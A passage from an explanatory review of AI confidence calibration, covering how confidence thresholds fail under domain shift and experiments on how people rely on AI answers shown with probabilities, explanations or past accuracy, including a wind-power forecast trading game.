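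Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the option it favors is right and 0.01 if that option is wrong.

After training on arithmetic, models' confidence tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Even after training on medicine, their confidence mostly tracked consistency on other medical topics. On those topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors on its own, because its false beliefs can be as firm as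 its true ones. They tested only small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

When a threshold is moved to a new domain, the same confidence may no longer correspond to the same error rate. A confidence of 0.9 might mean that the model is usually right on similar questions in the old domain, but only that it always gives the same answer in the new one. Raising the threshold may not help, because the model's most consistent mistakes remain among its highest-confidence answers.

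In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 10% error rate using labelled data, then applied them to nine kinds of changed data, with three training runs each. When they ranked decisions by the probability of the chosen option, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and in 5 of 27 for one with 4 billion. Using a score that also included the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced these counts to 5 and 3. On two of the new datasets, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have accepted a useful number of decisions there and kept the error rate to 10%.

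When a cut-off is moved from one kind of problem to another, the direction of the move can matter too. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set cut-offs for accepting the early steps of a model's written reasoning, with a target rate of 5% for accepted steps that contained an error. A cut-off learned on arithmetic gave an error rate of 14.8% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. One learned on GSM8K gave 5.1% on arithmetic, close to the target but without any guarantee.

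Some changes can be detected before new labels arrive. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of a model's recent decisions with its usual mix and detected 95% to 99% of the cases in which some categories had become more common. Detecting such a change is a reason to stop relying on the old cut-off, but finding a new one still requires labelled cases from the new domain.

### With few labelled cases

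One option is a wider margin. Saeed and colleagues calculated a cut-off from each of two labelled datasets, drawn from different tasks. Using the stricter cut-off everywhere led to the fewest budget violations, 3 of 27 for the smaller model and 2 of 27 for the larger, but the larger model accepted 53% of cases instead of 60%. The researchers noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. It also can't help where the most confident answers are often wrong.

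A margin can also be too wide. With 30 labelled cases and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, passing a case makes sense only when the failure rate is below 5%, so a user who treats the bound as the expected rate will hold everything back. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in decision calculations can backfire, and recommends including what the user already knows. If 100 earlier cases of the same kind had one failure, the failure rate across all 130 is about 0.8%, well below the threshold. That figure applies only if the earlier cases are comparable, which is doubtful after a change of domain.

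Another option is to have a person check the uncertain cases. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that first recalibrates a model's verbal confidence on labelled data, then sends every case below a tested cut-off to a human. The person should also check a random sample of the cases the model handles alone, because reviewing only the uncertain ones misses confident mistakes. Fifty such checks a day would produce 3,000 labelled cases in two months.

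If a system's stated confidence doesn't help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, the user should ignore it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess which answer a teenager had written. The correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Accepting only the most confident answers from those three would have selected more mistakes.

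A user in this position can still decide from the overall error rate, treating every case alike. This takes far fewer labels than setting a cut-off does. If 10 of 40 labelled answers are wrong, the error rate is about 25%, give or take 14 points. That estimate is precise enough for someone who can tolerate only 5% to decide against letting the model act alone.

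## What people do when shown an AI system's confidence

The thresholds in the last two sections help only if someone applies them. In a hospital or on a trading desk, a person often sees the AI's answer, perhaps with a probability or an explanation, and then decides. Experiments on these decisions measure how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they reject its answer when it is wrong. A display that makes people trust every answer more raises the first rate and lowers the second.

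It also matters whether the person and the AI do better together than the AI does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that in earlier experiments, explanations had made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. In its own experiments, people and AI together beat either one alone on every task, but explanations seemed to help no more than simply showing the AI's confidence.

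### Answers with nothing beside them

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. Some people could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the model was almost always wrong. In experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

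| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | ±10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | ±10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
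| 4 | ±10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI hardly ever said "I don't know". They also gave fewer right answers, so some of them must have given the AI's wrong answer instead of a right one they knew or could have worked out.

In experiment 2, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 30, close to the 28% of answers that were right. With AI, average confidence rose to 76, but only 10% of answers were right.

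Payment restored only a small part of people's willingness to abstain, even in experiment 3, which reminded them of the payoffs before every question. Payment did make them consult the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering makes money on average only if the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. In experiment 3, people without AI lost about half a cent per question, while people with AI lost about 6 cents.

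The effect may be weaker when the AI is usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this. They also asked the model for a brief answer without a probability, so their experiments can't show whether people would have been more cautious if they had seen "I am 20% confident" next to the answer.

### Probabilities and explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared several ways of showing people an AI's answer. In one experiment, 100 science and engineering students each solved ten visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a grid. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for every option. In another experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Both experiments had 20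 students per group, and the AI was right on six of the ten items in each.

"Recovered" means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
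| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 wrong answers, and those who saw explanations recovered from 13 of 80. A test across all four AI displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055, against the usual cut-off of .05).

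The two groups also received answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answers with explanations, and DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, gave the answers with probabilities. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities may also have helped by showing students the second most likely option, which they could try if they doubted the first.

The LSAT experiment gave the opposite result, and this time the differences were statistically significant. Students who read the AI's explanations followed it more often when it was right and recovered from its mistakes more often when it was wrong. They were also the only group in either experiment to score clearly above the AI's own 60%, while students who saw probabilities scored below it.

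One likely reason is that ChatGPT-5, which supplied the LSAT answers, often gave a very high probability to a wrong option, while DCNet's probabilities were more spread out. Readers can also check a written argument about a written question more easily than a verbal description of shapes. But the two experiments differed in task, model and quality of explanation, so it's unclear which difference mattered. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single display is best for every task. They had 20 students per group and didn't calculate in advance how many they needed, so they could also have missed real differences between displays on the puzzles.

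Explanations can raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy, so a developer who measures only confidence may wrongly conclude that the explanations help. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then dipped to 48.8% at the last step. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

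In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. The AI's explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, but lowered it where the AI was wrong.

### Overall accuracy and the record on similar cases

The 27 students also knew that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, but this was a poor guide to whether they should change their own answers. The published percentages imply that when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right in 108 of 206 cases, or 52%. People and AI systems tend to agree on easy items, so an AI's accuracy in disagreements can be much lower than its overall accuracy. The puzzles were also hard, which lowered the AI's accuracy. An interval has the same problem when its coverage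 is right on average but wrong in the hours that matter.

An alternative is to show the AI's record on similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people, who used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each person judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

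One group worked without AI, and a second saw only the AI's answers. A third saw the answers and was also told at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. A fourth saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and a fifth saw its accuracy for similar people, for example 82.5%. The researchers calculated that accuracy by sorting people into subgroups according to where the AI tended to make mistakes, then measuring how often it was right in each subgroup.

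The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's confidence and record were both above 80% for four of its eight mistakes and both below 80% for the other four. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's fitted models, for a 37-year-old who got eight practice cases right.

| Shown to participants | Average score | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers shown as reliable | Followed wrong answers shown as doubtful |
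|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 93% | 85% | 61% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 88% | 69% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 97% | 94% | 49% |
| Answer and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 47% |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made little difference to their scores. People shown its confidence or its record on similar cases scored significantly better than people working without AI. The evidence that they also did better than people shown only the AI's answer is weaker, with a gain of about two standard errors for confidence and one and a half for the record. Always copying the AI would have scored 80%, and the best group got one more answer right in 40 cases than that.

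That gain came mostly from people following right answers more often. Both displays made people more skeptical of mistakes shown as doubtful and more trusting of mistakes shown as reliable, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Which effect is larger depends on the share of a system's mistakes that come with high confidence, which the researchers had fixed at half. A system whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones would make fewer confident mistakes, so the same display would help more.

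In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Wang and the other researchers from this study, with a colleague from a medical center, use its results to advise on AI tools for physicians. They recommend showing the AI's record on similar cases, which they describe as especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The study's results only partly support this. People who saw the record followed the AI's confident mistakes more often than people who saw neither the record nor confidence scores. They followed them slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Confidence scores also did at least as well as the record overall.

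The researchers picked cases in which both signals were on the same side of 80%, so the study compared two ways of presenting much the same warning and couldn't show which signal carries better information. In practice the two can disagree. The record is then the better guide if it comes from enough cases, because it is a count of actual mistakes.

### Trading before a storm

The income task counted both kinds of mistake equally. Forecasters in IEA Wind Task 36, an international wind energy program, designed a game with unequal losses to find out why the power industry was slow to use probabilistic forecasts. *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 120 players, including people from the industry.

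Players sold the next day's output of an offshore wind farm. At wind speeds of around 25 meters per second, turbines shut down to prevent damage, and the farm must then buy expensive replacement power. In each of 20 real forecast situations, players chose whether to sell all or half of the expected output.

| Sold | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| Half | 0 | +2,500 |

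Selling half earns 2,500 less than selling everything if there is no shutdown, and 5,000 more if there is one. Players should therefore sell half when the chance of a shutdown is above 2,500 / (2,500 + 5,000), or one third. At a 20% risk, selling everything earns 3,000 on average and selling half earns 2,000. At 40%, selling everything earns 1,000 and selling half earns 1,500.

Players first made a decision using single-value forecasts of wind speed and power. They then saw charts with quantiles from an ensemble of forecasts, and kept or changed their decision. The range covering the middle half of final balances was 33% narrower with the probabilistic forecasts, and all the highest scores came from decisions made with them.

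This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Players always saw the probabilistic forecast second, so part of any gain may have come from reconsidering their decision. A narrower range of balances means that players made more similar decisions, not necessarily better ones. If everyone had sold half every time, all the balances would have been identical. Luck also affects the top scores in a game of 20 rounds. Möhrlen and colleagues designed a second game to fix the ordering problem, with 40 cases and each type of forecast in its own block.

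Players in the first game also sometimes misread the range they were shown. *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2021), an earlier report on 105 players, found that the benefit varied from case to case. In one case with a narrow range, players concluded that there would be no shutdown, sold everything and lost. Many players also wanted a single best guess within the range.

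The charts made the decision harder than necessary because they never showed the probability that players needed. In the published example, the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles on the wind speed chart indicated danger, which suggests a risk of 20% to 30%. The quantiles from 0.1 to 0.4 on the power chart showed lost output, which suggests a risk of about 40%. Those figures are on opposite sides of the one-third threshold, so a player could have justified either choice.

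Hourly quantiles also can't give the chance of at least one shutdown during the period, which decided the payoff. If the risk is 10% in each of five hours, the risk over all five is 10% if the same storm causes every shutdown, and 41% if the hours are independent. Selling everything is right only in the first case, but the hourly chart looks the same in both.

### What a display should show

When the costs of errors are known, a display should start with the number that determines the decision. In the wind game, it could say "Chance of a shutdown tomorrow: 40%. Above 33%, sell half." When the decision is about an amount, such as how much power to buy, that number is the quantile that fits the costs. This recommendation rests on the arithmetic of costs, since none of these experiments compared such a display with a full range. But the wind game shows how much readers have to work out from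 a chart of quantiles, and the film questions show that people can't be relied on to judge for themselves when a guess is worth the risk.

The system should show its record on similar cases next to the stated probability, which may be miscalibrated. The record should include a count, such as "33 right out of 40", and not just "82.5%", because a record of 82.5% can be distinguished from an overall accuracy of 80% over 4,000 cases but not over 40. If the system records people's own first answers, it can also report how often the AI was right when they disagreed with it. For the 27 students, that would have been far more useful than the 76%.

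A full range is most useful to people whose costs change from one decision to the next, or who need to know how bad the outcome could be. It also suits forecasters who publish for many users, such as the Belgian grid operator, because each user can choose the quantile that fits their own costs. Adding a best guess, as the players wanted, would make the range easier to read, but it may also draw people toward the middle of the range, which is the wrong value to act on when one error costs much more than the other.

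When an AI's confidence is below the user's threshold, it is sometimes best not to show its answer. Showing it risks the result Marcoccia and colleagues found, where people adopted wrong answers and became surer of them. Withholding it leaves people free to say "I don't know".

Another option is to let the system decide the cases where it is confident. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if a rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule would also accept any wrong answer whose probability was far enough ahead, and it still needs a test on new people because the researchers applied it to answers they had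 already collected.
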